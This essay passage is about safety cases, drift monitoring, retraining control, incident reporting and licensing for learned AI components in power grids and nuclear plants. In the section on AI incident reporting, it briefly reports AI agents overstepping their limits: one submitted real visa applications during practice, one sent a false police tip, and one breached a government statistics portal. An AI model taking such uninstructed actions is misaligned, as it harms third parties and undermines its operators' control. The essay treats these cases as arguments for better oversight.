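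The simplest check compares recent inputs with the training data. Suppose several large solar farms join the grid. The operator sorts midday solar output into three bands and compares this spring's output with that of the springs in the training data, so that ordinary seasonal changes don't cause false alarms.

| Midday solar output | Training data | This spring |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 MW | 50% | 30% |
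| 1,000 to 2,000 MW | 30% | 25% |
| Over 2,000 MW | 20% | 45% |

One common measure, the population stability index, takes the change in each band's share and multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old one. It then adds up the results:

- (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30/0.50) ≈ 0.10
- (0.25 − 0.30) × ln(0.25/0.30) ≈ 0.01
- (0.45 − 0.20) × ln(0.45/0.20) ≈ 0.20
- Total ≈ 0.31

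As a rule of thumb, an index above 0.25 indicates a large change. The index does not measure whether the change matters for safety, and it can miss unusual combinations of inputs that are each normal on their own. To detect such combinations, the operator can train a second model to distinguish old records from new ones. If the model succeeds much more often than chance, the data has changed.

Batteries are harder to detect. Suppose thousands of households install batteries that charge at midday and power their homes in the evening. On a cold evening, many of them run out around seven o'clock, and demand jumps. The model's inputs do not include the batteries, so the weather, the time of day and the last few imbalances may all look familiar. But the relationship between these inputs and the imbalance that follows has changed, and the operator can see this only in the model's errors.

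Those errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the model's average error is 100 megawatts, and the batteries raise its error in stressed intervals from 200 to 600. Stressed intervals are 1% of the total, so the overall average rises by 1% × 400 = 4 megawatts, and a monthly accuracy report would look normal. The reserve floor and the supervisors may also keep the errors from having visible consequences.

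Counting only dangerous evenings is slow too. If the model becomes five times worse, so that it is dangerously wrong on 1 stressed evening in 7, the alarm set for the third such evening takes 21 stressed evenings on average to go off. It doesn't go off at all in about one winter in ten. An alarm at the first dangerous evening would be quicker, but a model that just meets its limit would set it off in nearly two winters out of three. Tracking smaller errors on stressed evenings as well helps, because there are more of them.

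In the case of the solar farms, the operator doesn't need statistics to know that something is coming, because it connects them to the grid itself. It can make each large connection a reason to review the safety case. Suppose the review finds that the fast drop in solar output at sunset will create seven new stressed evenings each spring, when the winter reserve floor does not apply. Even if the model is as accurate as before:

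- Dangerous evenings per year = 7 × 1/35 = 0.2
- Losses per year = 0.2 × 1/2 missed by supervisors = 0.1

That is ten times the entire target. Extending the 1,000-megawatt floor to spring evenings would cut these losses to 0.2 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.001 a year, if the floor worked as well in spring as in winter. A drift detector that monitored only the model would have missed this problem, because the model had not become worse.

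### Retraining as a design change

Retraining a model on newer data to correct for drift can change every weight in the network, so for safety purposes the operator is installing a new component. Industries that already control design changes do so in different ways.

Under 10 CFR 50.59, published in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner of an American nuclear plant may make some changes without the NRC's prior approval. The owner needs approval if a change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence or meet any of eight criteria. Four criteria cover more than minimal increases in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or an equipment malfunction. One covers new types of accident, and another covers malfunctions with new results. The last two concern the limits for barriers that contain radioactive material and the methods used to analyse safety.

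The owner has to record why a change did not need approval and report such changes at least every 24 months. The rule covers equipment and procedures, including the operator actions and response times assumed in the plant's safety analysis. A utility under a similar rule would have to consider whether halving its night shift affected its safety case.

Because the rule compares each change with an analysis that already includes earlier changes made under it, many small increases in risk could add up when a model is retrained often. The rule sets no percentage for "minimal", but if each retraining raised the risk by 5%, 40 quarterly retrainings would multiply it by 1.05⁴⁰, or about seven. The grid operator should compare each version with the previous one and with the one in its original safety case.

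Aviation regulators classify a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as the aircraft's strength, reliability or operation, and as major otherwise. An approved design company can usually approve minor changes itself, while major changes generally need the regulator's approval. When conventional software changes, traceability lets engineers repeat only the affected tests, but after retraining a model the operator would have to repeat every test. The European regulator has proposed banning learning in operation, which would avoid part of this problem.

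Medical regulators have gone furthest in planning for retraining. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve certain future changes together with the device, then make them without a new application. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes each change, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce it, and what effect it could have. The plan can cover manual and automatic updates. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has such a plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the version before the planned changes. That prevents small declines from accumulating between generations of devices. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that a plan should contain only a limited number of specific modifications.

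A similar plan would suit the grid forecaster. It might allow retraining on newer records with the same inputs and network design, provided that:

- the new version makes no more large under-forecasts than the original on stressed evenings that neither version trained on;
- the properties that engineers proved for the original still hold;
- it runs beside the current version for eight weeks before dispatch uses it;
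- nobody installs it between November and February, and staff can restore the old version within minutes.

A new input or a different kind of network would need a full review. The plan controls careless changes well, but it can't by itself provide enough evidence that the new version behaves dangerously no more often than the safety case allows.

### Evidence that never accumulates

The operator's original limit of 1 dangerous under-forecast in 350 stressed intervals required three years of operation without a failure, and the stricter limit of 1 in 3,500 required 30. A model retrained every quarter is replaced after a twelfth of the shorter period. With 35 stressed evenings a year, each version is used on about nine on average, and a version installed in spring might be used on almost none. Nine evenings without a dangerous error support only the claim that the model makes such an error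 on fewer than about 1 stressed evening in 3, while the safety case requires 1 in 35.

The simplest solution to this is to keep the same version for longer. But if the grid changes during a three-year trial, the early evidence loses value even though the model is the same, just as the Ariane 4 software's record lost value when the software was reused on Ariane 5. The operator has to weigh the risk of relying on outdated evidence against the risk of using a model that hasn't been tested enough.

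The operator can also replay 105 recorded stressed evenings with a new version, which takes a computer only minutes. This is a fair test only if the supplier never trained on those evenings, and it becomes less reliable when the same evenings are reused. A version that is dangerous on 1 evening in 35 has about a 5% chance of passing all 105. If the supplier tries 20 such versions, there is about a 62% chance that at least one passes by luck. The operator should therefore keep some evenings secret from the supplier and replace them after a few uses. Replay also can't show how traders would have reacted to the new forecasts.

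A third option is to run the old and new versions together and prepare for whichever predicts the larger shortfall. The combined forecast is never lower than the old version's, so it cannot make a dangerous under-forecast unless the old version makes one too. The evidence about the old version's under-forecasts therefore still applies, however bad the new version is. However, preparing for the larger shortfall requires more reserve and may leave too little room to absorb a surplus, the second hazard in the operator's analysis. It also gives no protection once the grid has changed so much that the old version's record no longer applies.

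Twelve operators running the same version could together gather 105 stressed evenings in an average quarter. Pooling these evenings works best if the operators' grids are similar and their weather differs, but neighbouring countries often have similar weather and different grids. One cold spell across Europe could produce dozens of stressed evenings that amount to a single test.

Each earlier version was in use for only a quarter, which is too short to establish that it met its limit. The supplier's record with those versions therefore helps less than it would if each had been in use for years.

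The most dependable solution is to make the safety case rely less on evidence about the model. If the floor were high enough that only 1 in 2,000 dangerous shortfalls exceeded it, a model that was wrong on all 35 stressed evenings would cause 35 × 1/2,000 × 1/2 ≈ 0.009 losses a year, which is within the target. The operator could then retrain the model as often as it liked, but the target would leave almost no room for losses from other causes. The operator would also have to pay for much of the reserve that the forecaster was supposed to save.

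### What made near-miss reporting work

Failures that cause no harm are the best source of further evidence. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood a similar approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

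The Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and publishes warnings. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Voluntary reports are much better for finding out that a problem exists than for measuring how often it happens, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

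Nuclear power relies more on compulsory reports. American plants must send the NRC a written report within 60 days of certain events, including some in which a single cause disables several independent safety channels. After Three Mile Island, the utilities also founded their own institute to analyse events and share the lessons. The institute addressed a different weakness from aviation's, because the earlier valve failure at Davis-Besse had been reported but the lesson had not reached the operators who needed it.

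Both industries protect people who report or require them to do so, and employ specialists to read the reports and tell others what they found. It also matters that reporting is easy. EASA's *AI for Safety Data Management* describes shorter aviation forms that fill in some details automatically, saving the reporter and the regulator time.

### AI incident reporting in 2026

No comparable system covers AI in infrastructure. The American state laws apply to developers of the most advanced models (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). A federal rule for infrastructure operators would cover cyber incidents (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but it was still pending on 28 September (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026). According to Jones Walker, the EU AI Act sets reporting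 deadlines of two to 15 days for high-risk systems.

| Scheme | Who reports | Deadline | Would it cover a bad forecast that a supervisor caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Frontier AI developers | 72 hours | No |
| US cyber rule, pending | Infrastructure operators | 72 hours, or 24 hours for ransom payments | Not as an ordinary forecasting error |
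| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | No |

Even a blackout might not be reportable under the AI Act. The forecaster is not high-risk under the Commission's draft, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to Freshfields, a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be "serious and irreversible" to count, and a utility could argue that a six-hour blackout is reversible. *Article 73* also limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights for some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. A power cut might then be reported to an energy or cybersecurity authority that doesn't ask whether a learned model contributed to it.

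American federal agencies have begun to address near misses, but for AI agents rather than forecasters. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 on training and testing advanced AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident count as near misses, and developers can share both with three federal agencies. In one recent case, an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real website. The definition doesn't cover a forecaster that underestimates tomorrow's shortfall, because that error is not an uninstructed action and doesn't compromise the operator's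 controls.

Recent cases also show that AI incident reporting falls far short of aviation's. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police. The company didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Fischer and Presta write that after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. Aviation reduced that risk by giving people who file reports some protection and sending their reports to NASA. The October guidance is too new to show whether AI developers will be candid without similar protection.

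A grid operator can start by keeping its own log of every dangerous under-forecast, what stopped it from causing a loss, and whether that protection worked as expected. In the grid example, the model's own errors, frozen feeds and market reactions produce about 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 dangerous under-forecasts a year. With the higher reserve floor, these under-forecasts cause about 0.0056 losses a year, so the operator would see more than 280 near misses for every loss.

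One operator would still need years to see a pattern. If 50 operators with similar forecasters shared their logs, they would have about 80 cases a year and could discover within one winter that, for example, household batteries were causing errors in all their models. An association of grid operators could collect the reports, as NASA does for aviation, if it kept names confidential and sent its warnings to both the suppliers that retrain the models and the control rooms that use them.

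## Who licenses, who inspects and with what powers

The grid operator voluntarily wrote a safety case, tested its supervisors and logged its near misses. A less careful operator could skip all of this, and the EU AI Act would do little about it as long as the forecaster stays outside the Act's high-risk class. Aviation and nuclear regulators can refuse a licence, shut a plant or ground a fleet, so they don't have to rely on an operator's goodwill.

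### Certifying a product and licensing an operator

A product certificate records a judgement about an item, while a licence permits a particular organisation to carry out an activity under conditions. The regulator can change those conditions or stop the activity.

Britain's nuclear site licence puts nearly all the duties on the company that runs the site. It has 36 standard conditions, and breaking one is a criminal offence. The company must control every modification to the plant and review its safety case periodically, usually every ten years. The last condition requires the company to keep enough competent staff and to assess any reorganisation that could affect safety before carrying it out. An operator that wanted to halve its night shift, for example, would have to make a safety argument for doing so. These duties continue through decommissioning.

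In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a nuclear plant's owner and its control-room operators, and it bases inspectors at the plants. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The plant did not restart until 1989. A product certificate for the reactor would not have helped, because the problem was the staff's conduct.

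Aviation regulators use several approvals together.

| Approval | Holder | What the regulator can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Manufacturer | Order changes to every aircraft of that design |
| Production | Manufacturer | Limit or stop production |
| Individual aircraft | Owner | Ground it |
| Airline operation | Airline | Restrict or suspend flights |
| Pilots and mechanics | Individuals | Suspend their licences |

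Separate approvals let the regulator act wherever the fault is. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold it. The FAA grounded about 170 aircraft for inspection the day after the blowout, and later that month it barred Boeing from increasing MAX production.

If the grid had a similar system, one operator's discovery that household batteries were causing errors in its forecasting software could lead to a binding order to everyone using that version. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, finds that the FAA's powers already cover AI in aircraft and air traffic control, though its rules have gaps.

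### Letting manufacturers check themselves

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every drawing and test, so the law lets it delegate checks to manufacturers' employees. From 2009, large manufacturers carried out these checks through internal units whose members the company chose. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had fewer than 50 staff. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the members who replied reported undue pressure.

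In December 2020, Congress changed how the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers. The FAA must now individually approve each member of a manufacturer's certification unit, and the law forbids managers from interfering with the members' work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. For critical design features, the FAA must also do its own review of the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the related compliance findings.

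These changes have helped only partly. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. The FAA had also taken back the final sign-off on individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing sign off on them again in alternate weeks.

Regulators of AI will face the same shortage of expertise, probably a worse one, because the people who understand a model best usually work for its supplier. Some delegation therefore seems unavoidable. The American experience suggests that a regulator should at least approve the people who do the checks, and should itself check the assumptions on which everything else depends. In the grid example, those would include how many bad forecasts the supervisors catch.

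### The NRC's position on AI

The NRC examines how a plant uses AI within activities it already regulates, rather than regulating AI as a technology. The Southwest Research Institute study, which the NRC published in October 2024, reviewed the agency's regulations and more than 500 guides. In November 2026 the NRC still described the framework as "generally sufficient". Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, called the regulations flexible enough in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, but said it was harder to verify whether an AI system is explainable enough to meet them.

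About one in seven guides, 71 in all, have potential gaps, and Nuclear Engineering International lists eight kinds. Some guides assume that a person will do a task that AI could now do. Others give too little guidance on judging a learned model's calculations. The training guides don't make clear whether operators should still practise on controls that AI normally handles, or whether they need a switch to take over. Regulations on emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of materials require physics-based models, which makes it hard to use a purely learned one.

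An NRC working group then considered nine ways to fill the gaps. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that the group preferred various kinds of guidance, including a single guide for all AI. Its least preferred options included writing new regulations, relying on industry standards and doing nothing. The group acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

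Most of NRC's 2026 work on AI has been research. Its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a March session on a draft report about an "AI tabletop" exercise, which worked through a safety analysis of machine learning that monitors equipment. Richard Hawkins of the University of York spoke about assuring machine learning the same day. NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) include technical studies from April and May on remote and autonomous reactor operation. The agency has also sought research on whether its cybersecurity controls cover AI, according to OrangeSlices AI's *NRC Targets AI and Nuclear Cybersecurity in New Small Business Solicitation*. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) says the agency is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under a September executive order, so anyone searching for this work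 now needs the new term, which covers the same technologies.

The NRC has moved faster on its own use of AI. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) covers tools for reviewing applications and preparing inspections, not rules for plants. An NRC official said in June that AI was already shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

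In March 2026, the NRC issued its final Part 53 rule, which Nuclear Engineering International (2026) describes as the first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989. The rule applies to any type of reactor and lets designers use risk analyses to work out which safety requirements they need. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed another 553 pages of licensing changes in July.

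Rules based on risk analysis suit pumps and valves, which have known failure rates. They suit learned components less well because, as CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say in their joint principles, nobody can yet quantify how often one will fail. A designer could still use Part 53 by assuming that the component always fails and showing that the plant stays safe anyway, but the NRC would have to require this.

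The NRC also expects to cut baseline inspection hours at operating plants by 38%. Its chairman says this reflects the industry's good safety performance and lets inspectors concentrate on what matters most. The cut is reasonable for equipment with decades of records, but learned components have no such records, and inspectors will need more time for them if plants start to use them in more important roles.

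### What American reactors use AI for

Most of the 94 American reactors have taken up AI in 2026, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). This is less dramatic than it sounds, since the article's leading example, NIVA, is an assistant for searching documents. It answers questions about regulations and industry standards and finds records of past events, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, took part in the six-month pilot. One of its senior vice-presidents said the company was exploring how AI could help employees find and apply the industry's expertise. The Diablo Canyon plant in California installed a related tool, which its supplier announced in November 2024.

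At NRC events in 2025, Westinghouse presented a machine-learning tool for planning how to arrange fuel in the core, and Duke Energy described AI support for renewing plant licences. The *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that plants concentrate on uses unrelated to safety functions. None of the operators or suppliers named here describes a machine-learning component that controls a reactor.

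Steve Saunders, a communications analyst, writes in Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* that four reactors already use AI in live operation without any AI-specific rules. Two belong to Constellation, which Saunders says uses AI to predict maintenance, plan fuel and monitor core temperatures. Constellation's statement about NIVA mentions none of these uses. The third belongs to the owner of Diablo Canyon, where the use the supplier has confirmed is document search. The fourth is a small research reactor at Purdue University.

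The NRC has no binding requirements written for AI, as Saunders notes. But AI in a regulated role runs on digital equipment, which must meet the existing rules for instruments and controls, and the plant must check whether the change needs approval. The NRC still lacks an agreed standard of proof for the learned part of the system. Saunders also contrasts the United States with other nuclear countries, but the principles that the United States, Britain and Canada signed in 2024 are not binding.

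Document assistants deserve more attention than either side gives them. At an NRC workshop in September 2025, a supplier spoke about using AI to help apply 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that determines which changes a plant can make without prior NRC approval. If an assistant misreads a document and an engineer accepts its conclusion, the NRC may not see the change until after the plant has made it. If NRC reviewers later use a similar language model, they could miss the same error.

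### Power grids and other infrastructure

American utilities followed grid reliability standards voluntarily until after the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed, and the control-room staff did not know it. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make the standards mandatory, and regulators can now fine a utility more than $1 million a day for each violation.

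The standards mostly concern the state of the grid and the people who run it. For example, an operator generally has 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand after losing a large generator, and the staff who direct the grid must be certified. These duties apply whether the forecast came from a learned model or an engineer with a spreadsheet. This is a strength, because an operator can't blame its software. But an operator can meet the 15-minute limit for years with a forecaster that would fail badly in the first severe cold spell.

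Guidance on AI itself is voluntary, so a grid operator would face no penalty for ignoring it. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies from six other countries published advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Utility Dive summarises its four principles as general awareness of the risks, assessing whether AI is needed and what could go wrong, governing the models, and building in fail-safes. An operator that followed the steps in the earlier sections would already have done most of this.

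*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, argues that governments have little time left to do more. It compares AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper proposes applying established practices for adopting risky technology to AI in infrastructure before systems become too expensive to change. Its recommendations are for federal and state governments, businesses and other bodies.

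Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. If the grid operator's forecasting model runs in a remote data centre, a local power failure could disable it when the operator needs it most. An analysis of the model alone would miss this common-cause failure.

The comparison with the internet is persuasive about timing, and is consistent with Leveson's estimate that engineers make most of the decisions that affect safety early on. It is less helpful for deciding which rules to write, because connecting a pump to the internet exposes it to attackers, while most of the failures in the grid example involve no attacker.

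### Four options for a legislator

A legislator who wants binding rules could extend product law, require operators to write safety cases, put sector regulators in charge, or place duties on the companies that supply models. The table shows how each option would deal with four failures from the grid example.

| Failure | Product law | Operator safety case | Sector regulator | Supplier duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
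| A data engineer deletes last January's records | Likely to find it | Only with access to the supplier's records | Only with the same access | Likely to find it |
| Traders react to the forecast | Unlikely | Likely | Likely, if it also oversees the market | Unlikely |
| The operator halves its night shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neighbouring operators share a model that fails everywhere at once | Unlikely | Only in part | Yes, if regulators compare notes | Yes, as the supplier knows its customers |

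Extending product law is the easiest choice in Europe, where the legal framework already exists. It also means small buyers don't have to examine models they don't understand. Legislators could add imbalance forecasting to the list of high-risk uses now, but this would mainly improve the supplier's work.

Safety cases put the duty on the organisation that knows the grid and can change it, but they cost money to write and inspect. Suppose two full-time inspectors cost £300,000 a year. The gap that the operator found in its safety case could have caused an average of 0.2 losses a year, or £20 million of harm. Inspectors who found one such gap every 60 years, and prevented only a year of harm each time, would save slightly more than they cost. At a small waterworks where a loss would do £1 million of harm, the same gap could cause £200,000 of harm a year, and the inspectors would have to find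 three every two years to cover their cost.

Sector regulators already have inspectors and legal powers, and they know when the systems they oversee are under strain. If their powers are wide enough, they can start regulating AI without a new law. But each regulator may have to learn about machine learning separately, and a supplier that serves power, water and rail could face three different sets of demands. A shared team of AI specialists would help.

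Supplier duties have a good precedent in nuclear power. Under an American rule, Part 21, a company that supplies a safety component must tell the NRC if it discovers a serious defect. The first notice is due within two days of a responsible officer learning of the defect. A similar rule would require the forecaster's supplier to warn every customer as soon as one reported a dangerous error. It could also require the supplier to keep training records and announce new versions, terms that an operator with little bargaining power may not get by contract. It would be unfair to make suppliers responsible for blackouts, because they don't decide how much reserve the grid holds.

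The four options can be combined, as they are in aviation. The second does the most for large operators, because only it requires somebody to show that the whole arrangement is safe. Small utilities would benefit more from product law and supplier duties, perhaps with a standard safety case that they could adapt.

### Objections to the comparison

Airliners change more slowly than AI models. Today's 737 descends from a design that first flew in 1967, while AI suppliers release new models every few months. Aviation and nuclear power may therefore be poor guides for AI, but the difference is partly a choice. A grid operator does not have to retrain its forecaster each quarter, and the evidence requirements in a safety case would give it a reason not to. The objection is stronger for general-purpose models, because their developers decide when to retire a version.

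The number of operators is harder to change. The United States has 94 reactors but about 50,000 community water systems, so regulators cannot place an inspector at every site. They can still inspect the few organisations whose failure would affect millions of people, such as transmission operators.

Engineers understand the physics of a wing or a reactor much better than the inner workings of a neural network, but they did not wait for a full understanding of software before using it. Sizewell B, which started up in 1995, was the first British reactor with a computer-based main protection system. Nobody could prove that its software was reliable enough to protect the reactor alone, so the plant has a second protection system that uses simpler technology and no software. A learned forecaster with a reserve floor behind it follows the same arrangement.

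The most serious objection to licensing is its cost and delay. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) puts the figures for NuScale, a small reactor design, at $500 million and seven years, compared with a proposed cost of $10 million and a required time of 18 months. The NRC's formal review took about three and a half of those years, at most about half the total. Even so, few industries could survive such costs.

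Regulatory delay can also kill people. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while gas causes about 3 and nuclear power 0.03, including its accidents. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If a slow regulator delays one by a year, replacing its output with coal would kill about 200 people (8 × 25), and replacing it with gas would kill about 24. Similarly, if a regulator blocks an AI system that forecasts better than a grid operator's current tool, the operator has to keep relying on less accurate forecasts. Regulators that require proof that AI is safe should therefore compare it with what the operator uses now.

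The comparison is supported by the spread of these methods to industries that look quite different. Offshore oil companies write safety cases, and carmakers analyse hazards in software that they update over the air. Britain required safety cases from its railways in 1994, just as it was splitting the railways among dozens of companies, and in 2006 replaced the safety cases with certificates based on each company's safety management. No passenger died in a train accident on Britain's main lines between February 2007 and August 2020. But by the end of 2003 the railway had also installed equipment that automatically brakes trains at red signals, which is probably a large part of the reason. The spread of the methods therefore shows that other industries can use them, but not that they work there.

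### The accident records

Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of dying in an airline accident or attack fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. American airlines went without a major fatal crash from February 2009 until January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died. Investigators then found records, which nobody had acted on, of 15,214 close approaches between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years.

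No one can say how much of the improvement comes from hazard analysis, risk targets and licensing, because over the same decades airlines also adopted more reliable engines, better simulators and equipment that warns pilots about terrain and other aircraft. Some of these changes came from the safety system itself, since investigators recommended them and regulators made them compulsory. Airlines would have adopted others anyway, such as more reliable engines, because they also save money.

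The nuclear accident record is too short to confirm or refute the usual benchmark of one accident with severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark predicts two such accidents. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but the chance of three or more would be about one in three even if every reactor exactly met the benchmark. Counting reactors instead of accidents gives five, because one flood disabled three reactors at Fukushima. Chernobyl's design and operation also fell well outside the methods described here.

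The death toll of a nuclear accident depends on whether it includes later cancers and deaths from the evacuation. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and a group led by UN agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the most exposed. Japan has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, but the evacuation and its aftermath led to more than 2,000.

A safety method that companies under commercial pressure regularly misapply has a weakness, however well it could work if applied properly. Defenders of the methods often reply that people had not applied them properly before the worst accidents. This is true of the 737 MAX and of Fukushima, where the owner had not acted on its own tsunami calculation. But the reply is too convenient, because defenders could say the same after any accident.

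The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same national regulator. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and the tsunami there reached about 13 metres. The reactors shut down safely, and local people sheltered at the plant. The two plants fared differently because Onagawa's owner had judged the hazard more cautiously decades earlier, and the regulator had accepted both companies' judgements.
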